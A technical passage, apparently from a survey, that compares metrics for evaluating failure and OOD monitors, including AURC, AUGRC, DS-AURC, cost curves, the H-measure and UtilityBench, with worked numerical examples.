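Excess AURC still depends on accuracy, as Traub and colleagues point out. In a large test set with error rate e, a random score has an excess AURC of about −(1 − e) ln(1 − e). This is 0.049 when 5% of predictions are wrong and 0.179 when 20% are, although the score is equally useless in both cases. Normalized AURC corrects this, because it is 1 in both cases, but S still does much worse than T on it.

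### The weight of a confident error

The difference between S and T comes from how much each error contributes to AURC. An error at rank r, where rank 1 is the most confident prediction, has no effect until the evaluator accepts r predictions. From then on, it adds 1/t to the selective risk at every step t. Averaging over all n steps gives its weight:

AURC weight = (1/n) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n).

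In generalized risk, the same error adds 1/n at every step from r onwards, whatever the number of accepted predictions. With the trapezoid rule, its weight is

AUGRC weight = (n − r + ½) / n².

The appendix by Traub and colleagues has n − r − 1 in the numerator, which would make the last error's weight negative.

With ten predictions, an error's AURC weight is 0.293 at rank 1, 0.085 at rank 5, 0.065 at rank 6 and 0.010 at rank 10. The confident error in S therefore counts for almost twice as much as both errors in T together. The AUGRC weights fall in equal steps from 0.095 to 0.005, so moving one error up a rank and another down a rank does not change the AUGRC.

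The difference grows with the size of the test set. With 10,000 predictions, an error on the most confident prediction has about 14 times the weight of an error in the middle of the ranking under AURC, but only twice the weight under AUGRC.

The weighting can give a better score to a system that is worse in two respects. Suppose system U makes three errors in ten predictions, at ranks 4, 5 and 6.

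| | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System S | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| System T | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| System U | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

U has lower accuracy and a lower failure AUROC than S, but a better AURC. Traub and colleagues built a similar example with 20 predictions.

### Five requirements and a formula

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for any metric that summarises selective classification over all thresholds:

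1. It should depend on both the accuracy of the classifier and the quality of the confidence ranking, since a system can avoid accepted errors by making fewer errors or by detecting more of them.
2. It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. Ranking quality should reflect how many swaps separate the actual order from a perfect one, as it does in AUROC.
4. It should work with any confidence score, including one from outside the classifier.
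5. It should work with any measure of error. Counting wrong answers is a poor measure when some classes are rare, for example, or when the model labels every pixel of an image.

They found that none of the existing metrics met all five requirements. AURC and excess AURC both fail the second and third. Failure AUROC ignores the classifier's accuracy and needs a yes-or-no failure label. The Brier score also depends on whether the confidence values are accurate probabilities.

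Averaging the F1 score for accepting correct predictions over all levels of coverage gives a flawed metric, because a more accurate classifier can score lower. With a perfect confidence ranking, the metric rises until the classifier reaches about 56% accuracy and then falls. By its formula, a classifier with 56% accuracy would score 0.71 and a perfect classifier 0.61.

AUGRC meets all five requirements. When failures are simply wrong predictions, it also follows directly from accuracy and failure AUROC. Writing a for accuracy and R for failure AUROC,

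AUGRC = (1 − R) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

To see why, we can draw two inputs at random and set the threshold at the confidence of the second. AUGRC is the probability that the first is then an accepted error. If both inputs are errors, which has probability (1 − a)², the first has the higher confidence half the time. If the first is an error and the second is correct, which has probability a(1 − a), the first has the higher confidence with probability 1 − R. AUGRC is therefore half the probability that either both inputs are errors or one is an error and has the higher confidence. Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the full probability.

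Under the formula, a classifier with 80% accuracy has an AUGRC of 0.02 with perfect ranking and 0.10 with random scores. Higher accuracy can offset worse ranking. At 95% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.93, AUGRC is 0.0046, and it stays about the same if accuracy rises to 96% and failure AUROC drops to 0.90.

AUGRC and failure AUROC always rank monitors in the same order when they score the same predictions, because a is then fixed. For an engineer adding a monitor to a finished model, AUGRC therefore adds no information about the ranking. It is useful when a method also changes the predictions, for instance by retraining the network or averaging several runs of it. AURC can rank monitors differently from failure AUROC even when the predictions are the same.

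### How often the choice changes the ranking

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, using the failure-detection benchmark FD-Shifts. The scores included softmax confidence, the entropy of the class probabilities, and versions of both that average several runs of the network. They drew 500 random resamples of each test set and ranked the scores by their average place across the resamples. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. Statistical tests on the resamples indicated that the ranking under each metric was stable, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance variation in the test images.

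This count probably overstates the effect of the metric. The researchers tuned some methods separately for each metric, so a method could enter the AURC and AUGRC rankings with different settings. In their rankings on the original test sets with the same settings for both metrics, the same three methods lead on four of the six datasets. On BREEDS, a set of everyday photographs, one method rises from seventh place to second with separate tuning, but with the same settings it is at or near the top under both metrics. Some other changes remain, such as the average of several softmax runs falling from fourth place to seventh on BREEDS.

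The clearest case is CIFAR-10, where Traub and colleagues looked closely at two methods. Deep Gamblers trains the network with an extra output for declining to answer and uses that output as the score. The other method runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures the entropy of the average prediction. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a higher failure AUROC, but among all 13 methods, AURC ranked it eighth and the entropy method fifth. AUGRC ranked Deep Gamblers third and the entropy method seventh.

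Four very confident errors explain much of this reversal. Of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors, only these four fell within the most confident 27% of its predictions, and each caused a sharp peak in selective risk. The researchers found that the images behind both methods' most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the classifier may have been right about some of them.

AURC is a risky choice when a test set contains labelling mistakes. In a test of 10,000 predictions, a wrong label on the most confident prediction adds about 0.001 to AURC and 0.0001 to AUGRC. The AUGRC values of the 13 methods on CIFAR-10 lie between 0.0041 and 0.0056, so a gap of 0.001 is large on this dataset. An evaluator who reports AURC should check the labels of the most confident errors. Checking a few dozen images is usually enough, since an error's weight in AURC falls quickly with its confidence rank.

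### The case for weighting confident errors more

Some researchers want confident errors to carry heavy weight. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, considered AUGRC but chose excess AURC as their main metric for this reason. They study classifiers that label Android apps as harmless or malicious and refer uncertain cases to human analysts. A confident error stays accepted as the threshold becomes stricter, so no analyst sees the app.

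They tested 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score on apps from 30 months. One classifier, DRMD, had the problem they were looking for, a high error rate among its most confident predictions. It got 13.0% of its most confident 1% of predictions wrong, compared with 5.5% of its most confident 10%. DeepDrebin, a simpler classifier, did not have this problem and had the best excess AURC. The two classifiers differed by 0.0087 in excess AURC but only 0.0026 in AUGRC. AUGRC values are generally smaller (a random score's AUGRC is half its AURC), but that only partly explains why the gap in AUGRC is smaller.

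Excess AURC and AUGRC ranked all 16 combinations similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91 (1 means the rankings are identical). Herzog and colleagues report excess AURC next to the classifier's F1 score because excess AURC still depends on the error rate.

The disagreement is about what makes a ranking good. Traub and colleagues showed that AURC can improve while accuracy and ranking quality get worse, but they measured ranking quality by failure AUROC, which gives every misordered pair the same weight. Someone who thinks S ranks its predictions worse than T does will reject that measure and see no contradiction in the different AURC values of S and T. The third requirement, that ranking quality should reflect the number of swaps, is based on the disputed assumption that all misordered pairs matter equally.

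A better argument against the heavy weight is that, in use, an accepted error does the same damage at any one threshold whether its confidence is just above the threshold or far above it. AURC gives the higher-confidence error more weight because it also averages over thresholds at which the system would accept almost nothing. In the simulated deployment by Herzog and colleagues, analysts could review 400 apps a month, about 12% of arrivals, so coverage was about 0.88. The error rate among the most confident 1% had little effect on the total number of accepted errors. That rate would matter to an operator who planned to act automatically only on the surest predictions.

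*Leveraging Data to Say No* adds a little evidence that the choice between AURC and AUGRC often makes no difference. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that rejects doubtful image captions and classifications by comparing the image with the model's text. A version that also consulted a collection of similar images and captions did better on both metrics. This comparison involved only two methods, so it had little chance of revealing a disagreement between the metrics. Some of the reported numbers also cannot be right if both metrics describe the same predictions. Generalized risk is never higher than selective risk, so AUGRC cannot exceed AURC, but for one test of matching images with captions Sarkar and colleagues report an AUGRC of 0.189 and an AURC of 0.162.

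AUGRC is the safer default for comparing methods over all thresholds, because a few bad labels cannot determine the result. Accuracy and failure AUROC together provide the same information and also show the source of any difference between methods. If the evaluator knows roughly what coverage the system will have, the selective risk in that range is more useful than any average over the full curve. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for such cases.

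### Scoring errors and unfamiliar inputs together

AURC and AUGRC evaluate a single confidence score, but a system may need one monitor for unfamiliar (OOD) inputs and another for ordinary mistakes. Separate tests of the two can be hard to interpret. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* compares two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into each other. CutMix improved the detection of OOD images but worsened the confidence ranking on familiar images, so the separate results don't show which network to use.

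The paper proposes to judge both tasks at once with two scores. Let s₁ be a score for unfamiliar inputs and s₂ a score for doubtful predictions, both higher for more suspicious cases. The system accepts a prediction only if it passes both checks:

accept if s₁(x) < τ₁ and s₂(x) < τ₂; otherwise alarm.

The paper uses confidence scores, so its inequalities point the other way. An accepted OOD input always counts as an error. Let K be the number of accepted predictions, k the number of these that are correct predictions on familiar inputs, and N the number of all familiar inputs. Then

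precision = k/K; recall = k/N; F1 = 2k / (K + N).

Precision and recall in these formulas count acceptances, not alarms, as positives, so precision is one minus the selective risk. DS-F1 (double-scoring F1) is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test set. The base model's mistakes on familiar inputs lower recall, so with a classifier that is 77% accurate, even perfect monitoring would give a DS-F1 of only 0.87.

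DS-AURC extends AURC in a similar way. Coverage now means the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk counts both kinds of accepted error:

selective risk = (accepted mistakes on familiar inputs + accepted OOD inputs) / K.

Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC takes the pair with the lowest selective risk at each level of coverage and averages those risks. With only one score, the two metrics reduce to ordinary F1 and AURC. The ordinary network did better on both metrics than the one trained with CutMix.

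The researchers then used softmax confidence to score doubtful predictions and paired it with each of 18 other methods to score unfamiliar inputs. They tested OOD images that resembled the familiar images, such as CIFAR-10 images for a CIFAR-100 network, and clearly different ones, such as handwritten digits. The next table gives DS-AURC for softmax confidence alone and for the best pairing in each test.

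| Familiar images | OOD images | Softmax alone | Best pairing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | similar | 0.202 | 0.196 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | clearly different | 0.368 | 0.313 | 15% |
| ImageNet | similar | 0.241 | 0.226 | 6% |
| ImageNet | clearly different | 0.098 | 0.077 | 21% |

Adding a second score helps noticeably on clearly different images but little on similar ones. On the similar images for CIFAR-100, the second score raised DS-F1 from 0.674 to 0.677 at best.

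For CIFAR-100, the best pairing on clearly different images included Gram, even though Gram alone had an AURC of 0.549, far worse than softmax confidence. A monitor that performs poorly alone can still catch cases that the other monitor in the pair misses. On similar images, a second threshold helped little. SIRC, which combines softmax-based confidence with a measure of the network's features into one score, had an ordinary AURC of 0.198, close to the best pairing's 0.196.

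### Why the best thresholds look too good

Adding a second score can never make DS-F1 or DS-AURC worse, because the evaluator can set the new threshold low enough that every input passes, which restores the original system. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* presents this as a guarantee that double scoring is at least as good as single scoring. But the guarantee holds for any second score, including random numbers, because the evaluator picks the thresholds after seeing which predictions were wrong.

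For example, suppose an engineer gives each of System S's ten predictions a random second score, and the confident error at rank 1 gets the most suspicious value. One threshold on the random score then removes only this error. The other error is in last place, so the lowest selective risk is zero up to a coverage of 0.8. DS-AURC falls from 0.303 to 0.031, the value for a perfect order. This has a one-in-ten chance of happening, and the random score would be useless on the next ten predictions.

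Ordinary AURC has less of this problem because it uses one score, so each level of coverage corresponds to one threshold, whereas in DS-AURC the evaluator chooses thresholds again at every level. In a large test set, a random score could gain much less by luck, but the result is still a bound on what the system could do with ideal thresholds, and the paper calls it optimistic.

One of its experiments measures the gap for DS-F1 by applying thresholds chosen on validation data to a test set, then searching for the best thresholds on the test set itself. The OOD inputs were CIFAR-10 images in the validation data and handwritten digits in the test set. The second score came from ReAct, the clipping method described earlier.

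| Thresholds chosen on | Softmax only | ReAct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 0.244 | 0.249 | 0.260 |
| Test data | 0.272 | 0.303 | 0.319 |

Using both scores gives the best result in each row, so the second score still helps. But the reported DS-F1 would be 0.319, while an engineer with only the validation data would get 0.260. The advantage over the better single score also shrinks, from 0.016 to 0.011. Much of the gap comes from the change of OOD images, which greatly changed the best thresholds. For example, when softmax was used with ReAct, its best confidence threshold was 0.927 on the validation data and 0.371 on the test data.

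An evaluator can avoid the optimistic choice by using validation data to select one pair of thresholds for each level of coverage, then measuring the risk of those pairs on the test set. The resulting curve may be less smooth, and the achieved coverage may differ from the intended coverage, but the curve describes a system that someone could build.

### The share of unfamiliar inputs

DS-F1 and DS-AURC also depend on how many OOD images the evaluator puts in the test. Suppose a system accepts a share u of familiar inputs, is wrong on a share e of those, and accepts a share m of OOD inputs. If the test has ρ OOD inputs for every familiar one, then

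selective risk = (ue + ρm) / (u + ρm);

F1 = 2u(1 − e) / (1 + u + ρm).

The rates u, e and m describe the system, while ρ describes only the test set. In an invented example, systems M and N both accept 90% of familiar inputs. M is better at catching ordinary mistakes (e = 0.02, m = 0.40), and N is better at catching OOD inputs (e = 0.06, m = 0.20).

| OOD inputs per 100 familiar inputs | M: selective risk | N: selective risk | M: F1 | N: F1 |
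|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

By both metrics, M is better when the test includes 10 OOD inputs and N is better when it includes 100, although neither system has changed. With 100, OOD inputs cause most of the accepted errors, so the ability to detect ordinary mistakes has little effect on the scores.

The published results show signs of this effect. For the CIFAR-100 network, softmax confidence separated familiar from OOD images about equally well whether the OOD images were similar to the familiar ones (AUROC 0.81) or clearly different (0.79). But its F1 was lower for the clearly different images (0.57, against 0.67), and its AURC was much worse. This pattern would appear if the tests with clearly different images contained a larger share of OOD images, because that share affects F1 and AURC but not AUROC.

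The test with handwritten digits allows a rough check. A system that accepts everything has an F1 of 2a/(2 + ρ), where a is the classifier's accuracy and ρ is the number of OOD images per familiar image. With an accuracy of 77% and equal numbers of familiar and OOD images, this is 0.52. The best threshold on softmax confidence gave only 0.272, though it cannot do worse than accepting everything. The test must therefore have had more than three OOD images for every familiar one, a mix that few cars or hospitals would receive.

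An evaluator who knows roughly how often unfamiliar inputs occur in use can weight the OOD images in the test so that ρ matches. Otherwise, it is better to report u, e and m separately at the chosen thresholds, so that readers can put their own estimate of ρ into the formulas.

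## Weighting missed failures against false alarms

Monitors that catch more failures usually raise more false alarms. Whether the extra alarms are worth having depends on how bad a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. The metrics described so far all weight the two errors implicitly, but rarely in a way that an evaluator would choose on purpose. An evaluator can instead assign a weight to each kind of error and score a monitor by the weighted sum of its errors.

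### Expected cost and break-even ratios

Let c_m be the cost of a missed failure and c_f the cost of a false alarm. With failure rate π, detection rate D and false-alarm rate F,

expected cost per input = c_m × π(1 − D) + c_f × (1 − π)F.

*Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2006) starts from the standard cost model, which assigns a cost c_m to each missed failure, a cost c_f to each false alarm, and no cost to correct acceptances or justified alarms. Only the ratio r = c_m/c_f matters for choosing between monitors, because doubling both costs doubles every monitor's total cost and leaves their ranking unchanged.

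The next table applies the formula to the road-sign example, counting wrong predictions as failures and giving each false alarm a weight of 1.

| | Missed errors | False alarms | Cost of 1,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 200 | 0 | 200r |
| Monitor A | 82 | 102 | 82r + 102 |
| Monitor B | 60 | 80 | 60r + 80 |
| Monitor C | 20 | 250 | 20r + 250 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 800 | 800 |

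A never gives the lowest loss, because B misses fewer errors and raises fewer false alarms. Using no monitor gives the lowest loss when r is below 0.57, B does when r is between 0.57 and 4.25, and C does when r is between 4.25 and 27.5. Above 27.5, rejecting every prediction gives the lowest loss, which means that the classifier is not worth using and the car should always rely on its fallback.

The break-even point between B and C is easy to see from the counts. C catches 40 more errors than B and raises 170 more false alarms, or 4.25 for each extra error. Setting the expected costs of any two monitors equal gives the general formula:

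break-even r = (1 − π)/π × (F₂ − F₁)/(D₂ − D₁).

The second factor depends on the monitors, and for B and C it is 0.2125/0.20, or 1.06. The first factor depends only on the failure rate. It is 4 when 20% of predictions are wrong and 49 when 2% are, so the break-even ratio rises from 4.25 to about 52. An engineer who considers a missed error 20 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose C if failures are as common on the road as in the test, but B if only 2% of predictions fail there.

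This calculation assumes that D and F stay the same when failures become rarer. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption for medical diagnosis, where a disease can be rarer in one population than another but produce the same symptoms. The assumption is less safe for monitors. Suppose the road-sign failure rate drops to 10% because there is no more fog or snow. With the old values of D and F, the formula puts the break-even ratio of B and C at 9.6. But on the familiar images alone, B misses 30 errors and raises 60 false alarms, while C misses 10 and raises 200, so the true ratio is 7.

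### When to reject a prediction

The same costs determine which predictions a monitor should reject. Let p be the probability that a prediction is wrong, given its monitor score. Accepting it costs c_m × p on average, and rejecting it costs c_f × (1 − p), because the alarm is false only if the prediction was right. Rejecting is at least as cheap when

p ≥ 1/(1 + r).

If a missed failure is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should reject any prediction with at least a 10% chance of being wrong.

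Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, uses a different cost model. Every rejection has the same cost d, whether or not the prediction was wrong. Rejecting is then at least as cheap when c_m × p ≥ d, so the rule is

p ≥ d/c_m.

If d equals the cost of a false alarm, this threshold is 1/r. At r = 2, the first rule rejects predictions whose error probability is at least 0.33, while Chow's rule rejects those whose error probability is at least 0.50. At r = 50, both thresholds are about 0.02. Chow's model with ratio r always gives the same choices as the first model with ratio r − 1, so the break-even ratios in the road-sign example each rise by 1, to 1.57, 5.25 and 28.5.

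The first model fits a fallback that a failure would have made necessary anyway. If the classifier misreads a stop sign and the alarm makes the car stop, the alarm does no extra harm because the car should have stopped anyway. Chow's model fits an alarm that uses up the same resource whether the classifier was right or wrong. A malware analyst may spend as long on an app that the classifier got wrong as on one it got right, and a drone that opens its parachute ends its flight in both cases. For most safety monitors r is large and the choice of model hardly matters, but it matters when a rejection is nearly as bad as an error.

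Both rules need a probability, but many monitors produce only a score. Flores and colleagues point out that the probabilities do not have to be accurate everywhere, as long as the true risk is above the threshold for predictions above it and below the threshold for predictions below it. If the costs or the failure rate could vary, the probabilities must be accurate over the whole range of thresholds that might be needed.

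### Cost curves

An evaluator often knows neither r nor the failure rate in use. Drummond and Holte combine the two into one number between 0 and 1 and plot the cost of each monitor against it:

x = πr / (πr + 1 − π);

normalised cost = (1 − D)x + F(1 − x).

The normalised cost is the expected cost divided by the cost of getting every decision wrong. Each operating point is plotted as a straight line from its false-alarm rate at x = 0, where only false alarms matter, to its miss rate at x = 1, where only misses matter. B's line runs from 0.10 to 0.30, and C's from 0.31 to 0.10. Never raising an alarm gives a line from 0 to 1, and always raising one gives a line from 1 to 0. At each x, the option with the lowest line has the lowest expected cost.

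| Cheapest option | x | r if 20% of predictions fail | r if 2% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | below 0.125 | below 0.57 | below 7 |
| Monitor B | 0.125 to 0.515 | 0.57 to 4.25 | 7 to 52 |
| Monitor C | 0.515 to 0.873 | 4.25 to 27.5 | 52 to 337 |
| Reject everything | above 0.873 | above 27.5 | above 337 |

A monitor with an adjustable threshold has one line for each threshold. Its cost curve is the lower edge of these lines, so it shows the cost of using the best threshold at each x. The curve understates the cost if the engineer cannot find the best threshold.

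A ROC curve contains the same information, but a reader has to judge slopes to extract it. Cost curves also make it easy to see when a classifier is worse than a trivial rule. Drummond and Holte approximately repeated a published comparison of training methods on sonar data, which had used cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. With one method, the classifiers beat both trivial rules only for x between 0.28 and 0.75, and with another only between 0.25 and 0.82. The ratios 5 and 10 lie outside both ranges, so at those ratios giving every input the same label would have had a lower expected cost. Similarly, a comparison of safety monitors at a very high r can rank monitors that all do worse than rejecting every input.

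Because a cost curve is normalised, it shows which option has the lower cost and by what fraction of the worst possible cost, but not how much money or harm is at stake.

### The dispute over the costs behind AUROC

AUROC does not mention costs, but Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that it assumes them, and assumes different ones for each classifier. The argument begins with an operator who will know r when the monitor goes into use and will set the best threshold for it. The evaluator does not know r yet, and so averages the resulting minimum cost over the ratios that might apply. Hand proved that AUROC corresponds to one such average. If c_m and c_f add up to 1,

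average minimum cost = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

This holds for a ROC curve without dents. For other curves, Hand first fills in the dents.

The objection concerns the weights in this average, which differ between monitors. By the first rejection rule, if a share p of predictions at a given score are wrong, that score is the best threshold for r = (1 − p)/p. AUROC weights each ratio by the share of inputs that receive the corresponding score. Monitors B and C have only two outputs, so their ratios and weights can be calculated from the counts.

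| | Inputs | Wrong predictions | Ratio r | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: alarm | 220 | 140 | 0.57 | 22% |
| B: accepted | 780 | 60 | 12 | 78% |
| C: alarm | 430 | 180 | 1.39 | 43% |
| C: accepted | 570 | 20 | 27.5 | 57% |

Monitors B and C have almost equal AUROC values, 0.80 and 0.79, but the two values average the loss over different weightings of missed failures against false alarms. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and then comparing the numbers. How bad a missed failure is depends on the application, so the weighting should not change with the monitor.

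Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. Let c = r/(1 + r) be the miss cost as a share of the two costs together. The default weight is the Beta(2,2) distribution, 6c(1 − c), which is highest when both errors cost the same and falls to zero at the extremes. If L is the average minimum cost with these weights,

H = 1 − L / (L of a useless score).

H is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. In the road-sign example it is 0.34 for B and 0.19 for C. The gap is large because the default puts about 90% of its weight on ratios below 4.25, where B does better than C, and only 2.3% on ratios above 10. This makes the default a poor choice for most safety monitors. Hand calls it arbitrary and recommends that anyone who knows more about the relative severity of the two errors use other weights and report the default alongside for comparison. *A better Beta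 for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) later revisited the default weights.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accepted Hand's algebra but not the assumption that operators choose the best threshold. An operator may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They assumed instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen input and has nothing to do with the costs, and that every x on the cost curve is equally likely. Then

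expected normalised cost = 1/4 + (1 − AUROC)/2.

The weights on the costs are now the same for every classifier, so Hand's objection no longer applies, but this assumes an operator who ignores the costs entirely. Even a perfect ranking has an expected cost of 1/4 under this assumption, because a random threshold often fails to separate the two classes. Flach and colleagues also showed that the H-measure is closely related to the area under the cost curve. It differs in using Beta weights instead of uniform ones and in averaging over costs alone, which makes it depend on the failure rate in the test set. They thought neither change was better justified than the original.

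Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, restated the objection without referring to costs. Suppose an operator will reject every prediction whose error probability exceeds some value, such as 10%. The evaluator's guess about that value should not depend on the monitor, but with AUROC it depends on the monitor's own scores. They found AUROC coherent in one case, when the operator will reject a fixed share of inputs, for instance because reviewers have limited time. Thresholds should then differ between monitors. However, AUROC treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which they considered seldom if ever appropriate.

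A safety engineer differs from all of these operators. The engineer will choose a threshold deliberately but imperfectly, and usually knows that misses are worse than false alarms. AUROC is weak evidence about which monitor will have the lower expected loss, though nobody disputes that it soundly measures how often a monitor ranks a failure above a non-failure. A cost curve over the plausible range of x compares the monitors' expected losses directly.

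### Errors of unequal severity

A single ratio r gives every missed failure the same weight. When some errors are more serious than others, the evaluator can list a weight for each in a matrix. The matrix below is for a hypothetical classifier of skin photographs, which can also receive images unlike any in its training data. An alarm sends the patient to a doctor.

| True content | Model answers "benign" | Model answers "malignant" | Alarm |
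|---|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Malignant lesion | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar image | 40 | 5 | 2 |

The monitor should raise an alarm if the average harm from accepting the answer is above 2. Accepting an answer of "benign" with a 4% chance of malignancy has an average harm of 4, so the monitor should reject it. Accepting an answer of "malignant" with a 30% chance of being benign has an average harm of only 1.5, so the monitor should accept it, although the model is much less sure. A monitor that ranks predictions by their probability of error would wrongly give the "malignant" answer higher priority for an alarm.

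The matrix also means that an OOD detector needs a different threshold for each answer. If the classifier is right whenever the image is familiar, an alarm on "benign" is worthwhile once there is a 5% chance that the image is unfamiliar, and an alarm on "malignant" once there is a 40% chance. The number of matrix entries to estimate grows quickly with the number of classes, since a road-sign classifier with ten classes can make 90 different errors.

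*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate penalty for a wrong answer to each question. The benchmark has 15,000 questions for language models. Half have an answer, and the other half call for a refusal, for example because information is missing. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer to question i loses Lᵢ points, and an unnecessary refusal loses C_R points, normally 2. For each k, the evaluator keeps the model's k highest-scoring responses, replaces the rest with refusals, and calculates the average number of points. The UtilityAUC is the area under the curve of these averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

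Lei and colleagues proved that AURC, the average error rate among accepted predictions over all levels of coverage, can miss differences that UtilityAUC detects. AURC depends only on the positions of the errors in the ranking, so swapping a minor error with a serious one doesn't change it.

Four questions are enough to show this. Two are easy, and every model answers them correctly, at ranks 1 and 4. Of the other two, one asks for a historical date, where an error loses 1 point, and one asks for a drug dose, where an error loses 9. Refusals lose no points here. The last column gives the area before rescaling, which does not affect the order.

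| | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | AURC (lower is better) | Utility area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | date, wrong | dose, wrong | 0.42 | −0.75 |
| Model 2 | dose, wrong | date, wrong | 0.42 | −1.25 |
| Model 3 | date, right | dose, wrong | 0.15 | −0.44 |
| Model 4 | date, wrong | dose, right | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Models 1 and 2 make the same errors and have the same AURC, but Model 2 is more confident about the dangerous one. Models 3 and 4 make one error each. AURC prefers Model 3, whose error comes later in the ranking, while the utility area prefers Model 4, whose error is cheap. In general, UtilityAUC gives the response at rank j the same weight, wⱼ, that AUGRC gives an error at that rank. If the cheap question a is at rank j and the expensive question b at a later rank k, the two measures disagree about such a pair of models whenever

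1 + L_b > (wⱼ/w_k)(1 + L_a).

In the example, this is 10 > 3.3.

If every question has an answer and the model attempts all of them, UtilityAUC ranks models exactly as AUGRC does when each error counts 1 + Lᵢ instead of 1. The proof therefore supports weighting errors unequally more than it supports a new kind of curve. UtilityAUC does add a value for refusals, which lets it distinguish a justified refusal from an unnecessary one.

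Lei and colleagues tested 20 language models. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, the highest share of any model, but refused only 62% of the questions that called for a refusal, and its UtilityAUC was 0.730. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC, 0.823. It correctly answered 62% of the answerable questions and refused 92% of those that called for a refusal. The test used equal numbers of the two kinds of question, which favours cautious models. A service that rarely receives unanswerable questions could well do better with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison ranked responses only by whether the model had answered or refused, so it did not test how well the models rank their own answers.

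The best decision for a question known to have an answer is Chow's rule again, with a separate threshold for each question. If the answer is correct with probability q, the model should give it when

q ≥ (Lᵢ − C_R)/(1 + Lᵢ).

With the normal refusal penalty of 2, a medical question in the benchmark with an error penalty of 14.56 would require a model to have at least a 0.81 probability of being correct before it answers. But half of all the questions have an error penalty of 2 or less, which makes the required probability zero or negative, so a model that knows such a question has an answer should always guess.

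### Where cost figures come from

UtilityBench derives the penalty for a wrong answer to each question from the choices of language models acting as judges. Each judge sees four questions and picks the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model converts thousands of these choices into penalties ranging from 0.07 to 105. As a check, 25 people made the same kind of choice for 1,500 of the questions, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the judges' ranking. This supports the order of the penalties but not their size relative to the value of a correct answer, because Lei and colleagues chose the median penalty of 2, citing psychological research in which people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

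Safety standards are another source of severity levels. Petty (2025), in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, suggests that experts estimate how serious each type of error is, and illustrates how they might use the categories in MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard. In Petty's example, a false positive is catastrophic and has a weight of 0.90, while a false negative is critical and has a weight of 0.09. The standard ranks the categories, but Petty chose the factor of ten between the weights and presents the mapping as notional. A factor of 3 or 30 would keep the same order and could lead to choosing a different monitor.

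Some evaluators assign dollar costs to missed failures and false alarms. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested monitors for the small language model GPT-2 in an imagined customer-service system, assuming $50 for a missed error, $0.42 for a false alarm and an error rate of 2%. With no monitor, errors in 1,000 queries would cost $1,000. The best monitor cut this to $8.96, which Munigety reports as a 99.1% saving. But because a missed error costs about 119 times as much as a false alarm (r ≈ 119), raising an alarm on every reply would already cut the cost to $412. Relative to that, the best monitor saves 97.8%. The best way of combining the monitors also changed with the cost ratio and the error rate.

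Iannacone and Bridges built a cost model for computer security, in dollars, that covers labour, computing resources and the damage from attacks (*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, 2019). They consider the main drawback of this model, and of all earlier ones like it, to be that accurate inputs are hard to find. They therefore run a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to find which ones affect the total most, so that users know which estimates to improve. They found that few earlier studies had done this.

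The expected-cost formula gives the hundredth false alarm of the day the same cost as the first, which is reasonable only while people still respond to the alarms. The organisers of an early test of intrusion detectors warned that hundreds of false alarms a day make a system almost unusable, because analysts stop believing the alerts. Past that point, false alarms also cause missed failures. The formula also leaves out costs that build up over a whole mission, which a later section covers.

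### Reporting over a range of ratios

People often can't justify a single value of r but can agree on a range. Suppose a safety team settles on a failure rate of 2% and agrees only that a missed error is between 10 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives the weighted total of errors in 1,000 predictions, counting each false alarm as 1 and using the detection and false-alarm rates that B and C had in the test.

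| | r = 10 | r = 30 | r = 52 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 200 | 600 | 1,040 | 2,000 |
| Monitor B | 158 | 278 | 410 | 698 |
| Monitor C | 326 | 366 | 410 | 506 |
| Reject everything | 980 | 980 | 980 | 980 |

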